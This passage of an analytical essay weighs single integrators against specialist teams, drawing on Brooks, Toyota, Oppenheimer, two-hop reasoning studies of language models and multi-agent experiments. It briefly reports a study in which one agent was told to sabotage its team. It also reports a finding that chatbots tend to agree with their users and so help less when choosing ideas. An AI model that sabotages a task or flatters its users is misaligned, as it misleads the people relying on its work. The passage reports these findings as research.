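Brooks came to believe that the most important quality of a design is *conceptual integrity*, meaning that every part reflects the same set of ideas. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, he praises Reims cathedral, where eight generations of builders kept to one plan. In most other European cathedrals, later builders tried to improve on earlier ones, and the styles clash. A program has the same fault if deleting a file takes one command and deleting a folder takes a different one. Each command may be sensible, but users have to learn both. Brooks would rather leave out a good feature than include one that didn't fit. He thought this consistency was possible only if the design came from one mind or from a very few people who agreed.

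One person can't write a huge program, so Brooks separated a system's *architecture*, which is everything its users see, from its *implementation*. For example, anyone who can read a clock face can tell the time, whatever mechanism is behind it. An architect must be able to suggest a way to build each feature but should let the builders decide how to build it. The architect therefore needs much less knowledge than the whole project requires.

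Brooks learned the value of this separation from an expensive mistake on OS/360. His architecture manager had ten good people and wanted ten months to write the specifications, three more than the schedule allowed. Another manager promised to finish on time with his 150 programmers, who would otherwise have had little to do. Brooks gave the programmers the job. They finished three months late anyway, and he estimated that the inconsistent design added a year to debugging. This is one manager's recollection, and nobody knows how the architects would have done. The story also mainly supports giving the design to a small group, rather than to one person, since there were ten architects.

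For large projects, Brooks wanted teams of ten based on Harlan Mills's idea of a *surgical team*. The chief programmer, or "surgeon", specifies, designs, writes and tests the team's program. A "copilot" knows all the code and argues about the design, but the surgeon can ignore the advice. The other eight people support these two and include a tester, a toolsmith, a clerk who keeps the records and an expert on the details of the programming language. Two equal partners who each designed half of the program would have to bargain over matters such as who gets which part of the memory, whereas the surgeon can decide them alone. Brooks cites one small trial of the method, which had excellent results.

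A consistent design can still be a bad one. Brooks warned that architects tend to keep their first system simple and then load the second with every feature they left out of the first. Most of OS/360's designers were working on their second operating system. Their code for handling 31 December in leap years permanently took up 26 bytes of memory, and Brooks thought they might have left that task to the computer's operator. He advised managers to insist on a senior architect who had already built at least two systems.

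### Toyota's chief engineer

Toyota makes one person, the chief engineer, responsible for developing each line of cars. According to the Lean Enterprise Institute's *Chief Engineer*, this person leads a small team that creates the concept, makes the business case, leads the technical design and takes the car into production. Chief engineers usually have strong technical skills, but their most important duty is to integrate everyone's work around a coherent vision of the product.

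But most of the people who design the car report to the managers of their own departments, not to the chief engineer. IEEE-USA InSight notes that a chief engineer has at most a few support staff. Another article from the Lean Enterprise Institute, which promotes Toyota's methods, says that chief engineers have no formal authority over designers but can still have a lot of influence.

Suppose one department wants thicker doors to make the car quieter, while another has to keep the car light to save fuel. A chief engineer without formal authority can't order either to give way, so he has to persuade their managers that one choice better suits the car they have agreed to build. To do this well, he must know enough about both subjects to notice if a department is exaggerating its difficulties. The department heads may know more about doors or fuel consumption, but each is responsible for only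 part of the car.

Toyota has since moved formal authority closer to its products as well. It reorganised development and manufacturing into seven product-based companies and gave each company's president full responsibility and authority, hoping to streamline work from planning to manufacturing (Toyota, 2016).

### Strong and weak project managers

*Product Development in the World Auto Industry* (Clark, Chew and Fujimoto, 1987) compared 29 car projects at 20 companies in Japan, Europe and the United States. Each project developed a new model or changed an old one so much that more than half of its parts were new. The researchers used questionnaires, interviews and company documents to find out who had led the work.

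They called a project manager *heavyweight* if he was responsible for every aspect of the car, worked directly with its engineers and had about the same status as the head of a major department. A *lightweight* manager coordinated the work but had little influence over the design. Some projects had no manager, and the departments coordinated through their usual rules and hierarchy.

| Project manager | Projects | Average engineering hours | Average time to market | Average number of engineers |
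|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 or 6 | 6.9 million | 66 months | 1,421 |
| Lightweight | About 20 | 4.4 million | 53 months | 573 |
| Heavyweight | 4 | 2.3 million | 46 months | 333 |

The hours include an estimate of the work that suppliers or earlier projects had done, so companies that designed fewer of their own parts wouldn't look more efficient. The last column covers only 22 of the projects.

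Clark and colleagues adjusted for differences that make some cars harder to design, such as price and the number of body styles. Projects with heavyweight managers still took about 2.6 million fewer hours than those with lightweight managers, and reached the market nine months sooner.

Most of the heavyweight managers worked in Japan, where companies were generally faster and used fewer hours. When the researchers also adjusted for this, the advantage over lightweight managers shrank to about 1.9 million hours and five months. The remaining differences in time to market could have been due to chance, even between projects with heavyweight managers and those with none. The companies also chose which projects to submit and tended to pick ones they considered successful.

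Heavyweight managers also often led smaller teams drawn from several departments, in which engineers had broader assignments. In Japanese projects generally, engineers started designing the dies that stamp body panels before the first prototype was complete, and kept exchanging unfinished designs with the people drawing the body. Changes accounted for 10 to 20 per cent of the cost of these dies, compared with 30 to 50 per cent in American projects, where the groups talked less often and more formally. Clark and colleagues thought the whole combination made the difference, so some of the benefit probably came from specialists talking to each other more, as supporters of the team view would expect.

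The comparison also can't isolate the value of broad knowledge, because heavyweight managers are defined by their responsibility, influence and status. A lightweight manager might have understood the car just as well but had less power to change it.

Western companies later narrowed the gap. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Capturing the Real Value of Innovation Tools* reports that a follow-up study in the early 1990s credited this to stronger project management and other Japanese practices. But giving each car a strong manager can isolate the teams from each other. The management researcher Michael Cusumano told TCS, an IT company, that Japan's heavyweight teams shared so little with each other that developing a whole range of cars was becoming expensive.

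### Oppenheimer at Los Alamos

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, had to follow a much wider range of subjects. In a letter, *Oppie's Colleagues Affirm His Leadership in Manhattan Project* (Physics Today, 2000), Hans Bethe, who headed the laboratory's theoretical division, and his colleague Robert Christy wrote that Oppenheimer always knew about every relevant development in physics, chemistry and metallurgy, what was happening in the machine shops, and whether supplies were arriving. Bethe also recalled that Oppenheimer could understand an explanation long before the other person had finished it, and then work out what to do next.

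Oppenheimer shared this overview with others at the laboratory. A governing board of about ten people decided the scientific programme. About 60 group leaders and senior scientists met in a coordinating council to report progress and problems, and people from quite different parts of the laboratory often made useful suggestions. About 300 people could attend a general colloquium. Oppenheimer insisted on free communication, although General Leslie Groves, who ran the overall project, wanted to keep information in separate compartments. Bethe and Christy considered this insistence Oppenheimer's greatest contribution, ahead of his own scientific work.

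A crisis in 1944 shows how he divided the work. One group discovered that plutonium-240 often fissions spontaneously, so the planned plutonium bomb would explode before it was fully assembled and release only a small fraction of its energy. The laboratory needed a much faster way to assemble the bomb. Seth Neddermeyer had already suggested implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze the material inwards, but his group had only shattered it. The British physicist James Tuck then proposed shaped explosives, called lenses, to control the blast wave.

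Oppenheimer immediately reorganised the laboratory around the problem. He assigned leading physicists, including Luis Alvarez and Bruno Rossi, to ensure the implosion would be symmetrical, and recruited the explosives expert George Kistiakowsky to direct the work. Specialists had found both the problem and the main ideas for solving it. Oppenheimer had people looking for such problems, saw what the discovery meant for the project, and moved people and resources quickly. He could do this without being the laboratory's best designer of explosives.

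Bethe and Christy admired Oppenheimer as a director, and they were writing more than fifty years later in reply to a critic who had questioned how much credit he deserved. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* quotes Bethe as saying that nobody else in the laboratory "even came close to" Oppenheimer in knowledge. But Oppenheimer's friend, the physicist I. I. Rabi, calls him very impractical in OSTI's *Robert Oppenheimer*, a US government history, and says he "didn't know anything about equipment". Both men may be right, since someone can understand what an instrument shows without knowing how to build it.

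### Superman or the Fantastic Four?

Oppenheimer's laboratory was unique, so nobody can compare it with a similar one under a less knowledgeable director. Comic books allow a closer comparison between one mind and a team, because both individuals and teams create them. In *Superman or the Fantastic Four?*, Taylor and Greve (2006) studied how creators' experience affected the average value of their comics and how much that value varied. Teams produced a wider spread of results, from great successes to failures, but individuals combined diverse knowledge more effectively.

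In *Lateral thinking*, a talk about the benefits of broad experience, David Epstein explains that the researchers counted how many genres each creator had worked in, such as comedy, crime, fantasy and horror. An individual who had worked in two genres did worse than a team of three people who had each worked in one. But an individual who had worked in more than four genres did better than a team whose members had together worked in the same number. Epstein says the number of genres mattered more than a creator's years of experience, the number of comics they had made or the publisher's resources.

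This comparison comes close to testing the single-mind view, because it concerns the same range of experience held by one person or spread across several. The result would make sense if people notice connections among things they have done themselves more easily than they can explain them to a colleague. However, publishers may have offered the most talented people work in more genres, so talent may explain part of their success. A person can also learn to write both crime and fantasy without years of training in each. For metallurgy and orbital mechanics, the point at which an individual overtakes a team could be very different, or impossible to reach.

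Similarly, a researcher who studied patents told Epstein that since about the 1990s, inventors who worked across many classes of technology had made increasingly important contributions, while specialists' contributions often had less impact. The researcher thought faster communication had made specialists' discoveries easier for others to find and combine. This is compatible with Jones's evidence that inventors are specialising more, because people who can connect fields may become more valuable as they become rarer.

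Epstein's favourite example is Gunpei Yokoi, who did poorly in his electronics exams and took a job maintaining machines at Nintendo, which made playing cards at the time. Yokoi later designed the Game Boy from out-of-date technology. He succeeded partly by avoiding problems that required the latest knowledge. Designers of spacecraft or aircraft engines often can't avoid such problems.

Unusual combinations are also risky. The review *The Grammar of Diverse Knowledge Combination in Teams* (Boudreau and Kaushik, 2024) describes Lee Fleming's study of 17,264 patents. Patents that combined technologies in familiar ways tended to receive more citations, while the results of rarer combinations varied more.

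Boudreau and Kaushik ran an experiment on how teams combine knowledge. They randomly assigned 872 adults from fields such as business, engineering, law and the sciences to 218 teams of four. Each team had three weeks to design a new information technology product, including its technical architecture and a business plan. A panel of senior executives scored the designs for quality and novelty.

Teams with an intermediate mix of fields did best. A field had a measurable effect on the result only when at least two members came from it. The best teams had two people from one relevant field and two from another, such as two designers and two engineers. Their advantage was more than twice that of teams with only one such pair. Boudreau and Kaushik's statistical model explained almost a quarter of the variation in the scores. These same-field subgroups accounted for 54 per cent of the explained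 part, while the overall diversity of knowledge accounted for about 6 per cent.

This suggests that a team may not be able to use everything its members know. A lone specialist may struggle to get an idea across, as in the hidden-profile experiments, whereas two people from the same field can support each other. An integrator who already understood the field might also be able to support the lone specialist, but the experiment didn't test this or compare teams with individuals. It also lasted only three weeks, and established teams might make better use of a lone specialist.

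### How far the comparison with AI goes

Companies choose chief engineers for their technical skill and good judgement, and people with those qualities might have improved the project in another role. Oppenheimer's selection was different, because he had almost no experience as an administrator and his appointment surprised Bethe. Still, Groves was choosing among exceptional physicists.

People also remember successful integrators more than unsuccessful ones. Suppose strong leaders and committees run a hundred projects each, and the leaders produce ten triumphs and ten disasters while the committees produce two of each. Neither approach is better on average, but someone studying only the triumphs would find that strong leaders ran ten of the twelve. Clark and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing different kinds of management, but they too had few failures to examine.

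All these integrators relied on other people. The projects with heavyweight managers still had 333 engineers on average, and Oppenheimer learned what was happening from the scientists doing the work. Their success supports adding a mind with broad knowledge to a team of specialists, but it is much weaker evidence that such a mind could replace the team, because none of these integrators tried to work without one.

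An AI system could differ from these people by having expert knowledge in every field. It could then do much of the specialists' work as well as judge it, though the human examples don't show how well that would go. A system with less depth might still be a useful integrator, since Oppenheimer and Toyota's chief engineers did not need to do every specialist's job. But it would need accurate reports from the people or agents doing the work, and enough judgement to recognise which reports should change the plan.

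People who can do this are probably scarce. Only four of the 29 car projects had a heavyweight manager, even though the companies mostly submitted projects they were proud of. Some companies may have preferred to leave power with their departments. But where projects lack an integrator because suitable people are scarce, a developer that had trained one capable AI integrator could supply copies to many of them.

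## Whether language models combine the fields they know

An AI system in a chief engineer's role would have to use what it knew about one field while working on a problem in another. On Europa Clipper, for example, it could have known how damaged transistors recover and how the orbit was timed without connecting the two. Researchers have studied a much simpler version of this problem with questions that take two facts to answer.

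### Questions that need two facts

A *two-hop question* requires a model to connect two facts it knows, using a link that the question doesn't name. To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", the model has to get from the song to John Lennon, and then from Lennon to Yoko Ono.

A model that reasons in writing can write "John Lennon" and then answer an easy question about him. A stricter version of the test makes the model answer immediately, so it has to make both hops inside its network. The stricter version is a better guide to whether a model will notice a connection that nobody has asked about, because an agent planning an orbit can write out its reasoning at length but will write about transistors only if something makes it think of them.

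In 2022, Press and colleagues found that GPT-3 models often knew the two facts needed to answer a question but still answered it wrong. They called the share of such cases the *compositionality gap*. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) confirmed the gap in newer models, such as Llama 3, on a wider range of tasks.

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested whether models make both hops internally. For the first hop, they checked whether the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" made a model recall Stevie Wonder. For the second, they checked whether stronger recall of him helped the model use stored information about his mother. They found substantial evidence of the first hop but only moderate evidence of the second. Larger models did better on the first hop but not the second. Results varied with the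 subject, and for some kinds of question the models seemed to make both hops in more than 80 per cent of cases.

Questions about real people are an imperfect test, however, because a model may need only one hop if its training data included a sentence linking *Imagine* directly to Yoko Ono.

### Facts that nobody had written about

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided this weakness in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* by inventing the facts. They gave GPT-4o and three smaller models extra training on fictional people. A model might learn that Russ is married to Hay and, separately, that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 such pairs, the training also included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn how to combine the facts. For another 243 pairs, the training included only the single facts.

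The researchers then asked two-hop questions about those 243 pairs. The models generally did well when they could reason in writing. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance, although they knew the individual facts almost perfectly.

Balesni and colleagues got a different result when they changed how the facts were presented to the model. Llama 3 did better than chance when both facts had appeared in the same training document, or when both were in its context window. It could also combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, they trained it on the invented fact that a fictional woman's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who had created her favourite language. It answered about 20 per cent of such questions correctly when it had to answer immediately. It recalled more than 99 per cent of the invented facts and about 65 per cent of the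 real ones, so a model that combined them perfectly would have scored about 65 per cent.

Models can therefore combine facts they learned separately, but not reliably, and they do it more easily when someone has already put the facts side by side. This is a problem for the single-mind view, because a broad system would be most valuable where nobody has done so, as with the articles on fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome before Swanson connected them.

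### Where the second hop fails

A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. To answer a two-hop question without writing out the intermediate step, it has to look up the first fact in an earlier layer and the second in a later one. If it stores facts in random layers, about half the pairs should be in the right order by luck, so order alone can't explain scores no better than chance. When Balesni and colleagues forced a model to store the facts in the right order, it still failed.

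Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, traced the failure in a small eight-layer model trained from scratch on invented facts. The model learned every fact individually and practised combining some of them. It could then answer new two-hop questions if the second fact came from the group it had practised combining. Otherwise, its accuracy stayed close to chance however long the training went on.

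Russ and Hay illustrate the researchers' explanation. When the model learns that Hay was born in Showing, its lower layers learn to retrieve the birthplace, and its upper layers only convert it into a word. When someone asks where Russ's spouse was born, the lower layers are used to identify the spouse as Hay. The upper layers would then have to look up Hay's birthplace, which they were never trained to do. The model has stored the birthplace, but in lower layers that the computation has already passed.

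Zhang and colleagues tested this by making the model run through the same layers twice, so that the layers holding the second fact ran again. The redesigned model could answer every kind of two-hop question that the original had failed. Written reasoning has a similar effect. Once a model has written "Hay", the name enters the first layer as input, and the model can look up her birthplace like any other fact.

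In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) found no sign that practice teaches models a general method of combining facts, which might also have solved the problem. They trained small models on biographies of 100,000 fictional people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models correctly answered up to 97 per cent of questions about single facts but only about 1 per cent of questions that required combining two, such as when someone's friend was born.

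The researchers then added training texts that combined facts about some of the people. Accuracy on two-hop questions about those people rose to as much as 76 per cent, even for people who had not appeared in the practice questions. For people who had never appeared in a combined text, it stayed at 1 or 2 per cent in all nine versions of the training. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at about the same level for everyone. The models seemed to have learned associations between particular people rather than a method they could apply to anyone.

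Having the facts in the context window doesn't always help either. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test of seven short sentences. Three give people's birth years, three say that someone was born in the same year as one of those people, and the last is the question. Models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, could not reliably do better than guessing, which would be right one time in three. Balesni and colleagues found that a version of Llama 3 of the same size, which had also been trained to follow instructions, had some success with facts in the context window, so the type of training may matter.

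These experiments are a poor guide to the best models of 2026, which are far larger. Karmim and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 that still found the gap in Claude and Gemini models. However, Balesni and colleagues' results on real-world questions suggest that the gap may shrink as models grow. Karmim and colleagues also note that long real documents often mention related facts together, which might give a model practice that their invented biographies did not.

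### Technical and commercial staff at Procter & Gamble

At work, people usually bring the model a problem, so it doesn't have to notice a connection unprompted. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI used this way could replace a colleague from another department. The experiment ran at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company, between May and July 2024. The working paper covers 776 professionals with complete data, and the version published in Organization Science in 2026 covers 791.

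Each participant spent a day developing an idea for a real problem in their own part of the business, such as baby care or grooming. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in a pair, with or without a chatbot based on GPT-4. Every pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts who didn't know who had worked in a pair or used the chatbot then scored the 550 proposals for quality from 1 to 10.

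| Who wrote the proposal | Gain in quality over one person without AI (standard deviations) | Gain in quality (%) | Share of proposals in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | – | – | 5.8% |
| Pair without AI | 0.24 | 6.3% | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 0.37 | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| Pair with AI | 0.39 | 10.2% | 15.0% |

If the scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.37 standard deviations would move an average proposal past about 64 per cent of those from people working alone without AI. Individuals with AI did at least as well as pairs without it. For those who already had AI, adding a colleague made almost no difference on average.

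Pairs with AI were about two and a half times as likely as people working alone without AI to produce a proposal in the top tenth. Their lead over individuals with AI narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and their lead over pairs without AI was even less certain. But a company that plans to develop only its few best ideas might have good reason to pay for both the colleague and the AI.

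The researchers also examined whether AI helped people think beyond their own department. The experts rated how technical each proposal was, from 1 to 7. Among people working alone without AI, research staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff market-focused ones. With AI, this difference largely disappeared.

This fits the idea that a model can supply the knowledge of a missing specialist. However, a middling score on this scale could mean either that a proposal combined the two kinds of knowledge well or that it had little of either. The experts' feasibility ratings, which might have reflected better technical judgement, did not differ significantly between the groups.

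Pairs without AI tended to write proposals that were either technical or commercial, even though each pair had one member from each side. The researchers suspect that the more influential member usually prevailed, much as a lone specialist can struggle to be heard in a larger team. Proposals from pairs with AI were spread more evenly between technical and commercial.

AI was less helpful for choosing between ideas. Participants wrote five ideas and then picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50 per cent of the time, compared with about 37 per cent for people using AI, alone or in pairs. Picking at random would have succeeded 20 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest that chatbots tend to agree with their users, whereas a colleague is more likely to object. Participants with AI still finished ahead because their ideas were better to begin with.

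AI raised quality by 0.37 standard deviations for individuals but by only 0.15 for pairs, who already had someone to work with. The researchers use this difference as a rough guide to estimate that about 40 per cent of the gain for individuals came from help that anyone could use, and about 60 per cent from AI doing part of a teammate's job.

The models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably help more. But the task was easy for AI. It lasted a day, most partners didn't know each other, and nobody had to build the product. An early idea for a razor needs much less specialist knowledge than the electronics of a spacecraft, and a one-day project has no months of history to keep track of.

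### Patel's question about discoveries

Patel has asked why language models, despite their broad knowledge, have made so few discoveries by connecting facts. The two-hop experiments suggest this is partly because models that don't write out the steps are least able to combine facts that have never appeared together, and discoveries often depend on such facts.

Written reasoning removes that obstacle only after the model has chosen which facts to write down. The wording of a two-hop question, such as "the spouse of the performer", shows which fact to look up first and which to look up next. Swanson had no such guide, because nobody was asking what could thin the blood of patients with Raynaud's. If someone had asked, a doctor or a model might have quickly thought of fish oil.

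A model could instead work through the possibilities one by one. If 20 fields had 100 important findings each, there would be about two million pairs to consider. Computers can get through that many, but, as with Swanson's method, someone then has to decide which pairs are worth pursuing. The Procter & Gamble results are a reason for caution, since people with AI had better ideas but were worse at recognising the best one.

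Choosing among ideas is easier where wrong ones fail quickly. In mathematics, a proof either works or doesn't, so a model can try many unlikely methods and keep the one that succeeds. This may help explain why Hinton's example of a model connecting separate areas, the Erdős proof, came from mathematics. In medicine, each promising link might need its own trial, as fish oil did, so a shortage of medical discoveries could be due to too few trials as much as too few ideas.

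Connections are easier to check in an engineering project than in science as a whole, because there are far fewer of them. The 54 components of Pratt & Whitney's engine form at most 2,862 pairs in which one could affect the other, counting each direction separately. Engineers could have a model consider every pair in writing each time the design changed, so it wouldn't have to notice a neglected interface unprompted. It would still need up-to-date information about each component.

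## Experiments that compare one AI agent with several

Researchers can compare one AI agent with several more cleanly than they can compare one person with a team. When three engineers do better than one, they may have worked together well, or they may just have known more between them. Three copies of a language model have the same general knowledge as one copy. Luck aside, if they do better or worse, the difference must come from how they split the context, how they coordinate, or how much computing they use.

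### One model, five arrangements

In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested 260 combinations of model, task set and way of organising the agents. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six task sets. They gave every arrangement the same task instructions and tools, and tried to keep the amount of computing equal.

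The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an *independent* team, three agents worked separately, and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. In a *centralised* team, an agent called an orchestrator divided up the task, checked the results and combined them, much as an integrator would. In a *decentralised* team, the members discussed the task in rounds. A *hybrid* team had an orchestrator but also let its members message each other.

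*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a preprint by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), gives the results for each set of tasks. The changes in the table are relative to one agent, so the 81 per cent gain in financial analysis means that the success rate rose from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent.

| Tasks | Success with one agent | Best change with a team | Worst change with a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
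| Web research | 31.8% | +9% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office work | 62.9% | +6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line computing | 34.4% | +2% (independent) | −19% (centralised) |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (independent) |
| Making objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

The financial questions are easy to divide among agents. One agent can read the news about a merger while another goes through company filings and a third looks at the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combines their findings. A single agent had to do these searches one after another and covered less material.

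The Minecraft tasks are short sequences in which each step depends on the last. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The first two jobs didn't need their own agents, because looking up the recipe took one step and every agent could already see the inventory. The agents still had to exchange messages about both jobs.

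Independent teams did worst on five of the six sets of tasks, which suggests that agents need some way to check each other's work. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) reported that these teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. Those figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. The share of tasks that failed rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

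Teams with an orchestrator were also less likely than single agents to leave unused something they had already established, a kind of loss that supporters of a single mind expect teams to suffer. By the researchers' count, this happened in 8 per cent of cases with centralised teams and 16 to 25 per cent with single agents, so an agent can evidently fail to use information in its own context window. Rounding and unit-conversion mistakes, the kind that destroyed the Mars Climate Orbiter, fell slightly in centralised teams but rose in hybrid ones.

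### A threshold for adding agents

An agent that already succeeds at most tasks leaves a team little to improve and a lot to spoil. Kim and colleagues looked for the point at which additional agents stop helping by fitting a statistical model to all 260 results. Apart from a small term for duplicated work, it estimates the effect of team size on success as

(0.040 − 0.236 × *P*) × *N*.

Here *P* is one agent's success rate and *N* is the number of agents on a logarithmic scale, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. The bracket is zero when *P* is 0.040 / 0.236, or about 0.17 standard deviations above average, which is a success rate of about 45 per cent. The model predicts that adding agents will help below that rate and do harm above it.

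The threshold correctly predicted the effect of teams in 15 of the 16 pairings of a model with either the software repairs or the command-line tasks. But Kim and colleagues call it "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle", and their results support that caution. Decentralised teams improved results on office work even though a single agent already succeeded 63 per cent of the time. Centralised teams did badly on command-line tasks, where a single agent succeeded only 34 per cent of the time. The exact threshold is also uncertain, because the true value of the quantity estimated at 0.040 could plausibly be below zero.

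Results from the same set of tasks also tend to resemble each other, so the 260 results provide less evidence than 260 independent results would. When the researchers allowed for this, the 0.236 term, which creates the threshold, was no longer statistically significant. A single agent's success rate still predicted how well every arrangement did, but that mainly shows that some tasks are easier than others.

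The statistical model explained less of the variation in results as the study grew. In January 2026, Kim and Liu described a version with 180 combinations and four sets of tasks, in which the model explained about 51 per cent of the variation. The published paper adds the software repairs and command-line tasks, and its model explains 37 per cent, or 41 per cent with a different measure of each AI model's ability. The largest gain and the largest loss hardly changed. In both versions, the statistical model correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87 per cent of the combinations it had not seen.

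That success may not carry over to newer models. In the preprint, Kim and colleagues tried three newer models on web research. Each time, the statistical model predicted that the hybrid team would do best, but another kind of team did better. The best teams succeeded on 48 to 50 per cent of the tasks, compared with 34 to 45 per cent for single agents, so teams still helped more capable models where one agent often failed.

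One of today's agents would usually fail at a spacecraft project, so such a project would almost certainly be below the threshold. But the command-line results show that a team may do no better than one agent on a task that is too hard for one agent.

### Paying for the same amount of work

A team may also do better because it does more work. Kim and colleagues report that every arrangement had the same budget of reasoning tokens, but the preprint's settings allowed a single agent at most ten steps, while the three agents under an orchestrator could take three steps each in up to five rounds, or 45 in total. Centralised teams took about 28 turns on average, compared with about seven for single agents. Some of the gain in financial analysis may therefore come from extra work. The Minecraft losses are harder to attribute to this difference, because the teams took more turns and still did worse.

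Tran and Kiela, who used the data processing inequality to argue for a single agent, controlled the budget more directly by limiting the number of tokens a system could spend on working out its answer. They compared one agent with five kinds of team on questions that required several facts. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0 per cent across four models and two sets of questions. The best kind of team, in which two agents answered and then criticised each other, averaged 38.0 per cent. With only 100 tokens, the same kind of team averaged 37.0 per cent and the single agent 29.0 per cent, but 100 tokens were too few for either to reason usefully.

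Even a fixed limit on reasoning may not make the comparison fair. Google's Gemini models, working alone, seemed to stop reasoning well before they reached the limit. Teams called the same model several times and so produced more reasoning in total. Tran and Kiela found that asking a single Gemini agent to consider ambiguities and possible interpretations before answering generally improved its results.

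*At Equal Inference Cost* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, September 2026) compared a single agent with a team of a planner, an actor and a critic, all running on the same small model with 7 billion parameters. It counted calls to the model instead of tokens, and allowed each arrangement the same total number of calls while an automated process improved the agents' instructions.

On 134 tasks in a simulated household, the team succeeded 76.9 per cent of the time and the single agent 75.4 per cent. The team solved nine tasks that the single agent failed, and the single agent solved seven that the team failed. This difference could easily be due to chance. The team also needed 1.8 times as many calls per task once the process was over. On a shopping test, the team scored lower than the single agent, though that difference could also be due to chance.

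The planner and critic contributed almost nothing. The process left both without special instructions, and the critic never changed what the acting agent did. A model this small may be unable to play distinct roles well, so the result is weak evidence about the much larger models that companies would use on a serious project. The result does show that assigning different roles to copies of a model doesn't necessarily give them different abilities.

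### Searching in several places at once

A team of agents can be worth the extra computing it uses when a single agent would have trouble using that much. Anthropic described such a case in a 2025 article, *How we built our multi-agent research system*. A lead agent plans the research, sends several others to search in parallel, and combines what they find. On Anthropic's internal tests, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 agents led by Claude Opus 4 scored 90.2 per cent higher than Opus 4 alone.

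Anthropic reported that teams of agents used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and single agents about four times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as one agent. Tran and Kiela cite Anthropic's article as arguing that much of the teams' advantage comes from this additional computing. Someone who needs a thorough answer quickly may find the extra computing worth the money, but the advantage doesn't show that several agents think better than one.

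Each agent in a team also has its own context window. Suppose a project has three million tokens of records and each agent can take in one million. A single agent has to read the records in three batches and summarise each before starting the next. Three agents could read one batch each at the same time and send their summaries to a fourth. Both arrangements depend on three summaries, so the single agent no longer avoids handoffs, and the team finishes sooner.

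A team of agents can compete with a single agent when the text is long or cluttered, even if it all fits in one context window. In Tran and Kiela's tests, teams became competitive when the text was badly corrupted. A team can give each agent only the part it needs, or have one agent filter the material for the others. Either approach helps only if the agent dividing or filtering the material can tell what will matter.

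### Teams that compromise with their expert

Some teams are more like teams of specialists because their models know different things. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested whether such teams do as well as their best member. The teams answered 100 questions from each of five standard tests. Four agents discussed each question for four rounds and then voted.

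| Test | Best single model | Team not told who was best | Team told who was best | Always following the best member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (academic knowledge) | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

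In Pappu and colleagues' results, teams that were told who their best member was fell about 4 to 24 per cent short of that member. The paper gives the range for these teams as 6.3 to 41.1 per cent, but those figures compare the last column with teams that were not told. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, the gap between 47.5 and 28 is 41 per cent of 47.5.

The last column is also a demanding standard, because the best member could change with every question. When the researchers told teams which member was strongest on each question, the teams did better than the single model that was best overall on four of the five tests. A real team would have to work out for itself who was strongest. Without that help, the teams did slightly worse than the best single model on four tests and much worse in mathematics.

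The failure is clearer in tasks where one agent had the expert knowledge and the others did not. In one task, teams imagined a crash landing on the Moon and ranked 15 items by usefulness. One agent had NASA's reasons for the correct ranking. The teams' errors were about 79 per cent larger than that agent's when it worked alone. Naming the expert didn't help, as the teams' errors were then about 82 per cent larger than the expert's. Teams also did badly on a version of the student-president problem that Stasser and Titus had given to people.

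The agents tended to compromise with the expert. In one discussion, the expert argued against ranking a portable heater higher, because the crew would be on the sunlit side of the Moon and their spacesuits controlled their temperature. Another agent acknowledged the expert's points but proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. If the expert has the right answer, averaging it with three worse ones gives the group a worse answer than the expert's own.

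In the Moon and student-president tasks, teams did worse when the non-expert agents proposed more compromises or the expert gave way, and better when the non-experts deferred to the expert. These are correlations, so disagreements on harder problems might have produced both the compromises and the errors. The pattern was similar in the third task, about survival at sea, but could have been due to chance.

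Teams fell further behind their expert as the researchers increased the number of agents from two to eight. Compromise did help when the researchers told one agent to sabotage its team. The others diluted its bad advice too, and the results hardly suffered.

The experiment's rules may have made the problem worse, because the expert had only one vote in four. Toyota's chief engineers also lack formal authority, but they have standing, and their teams expect them to integrate the design. The ranking tasks also used two older, inexpensive models, so stronger ones might defer more reliably to the expert.

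### Good agents that coordinate badly

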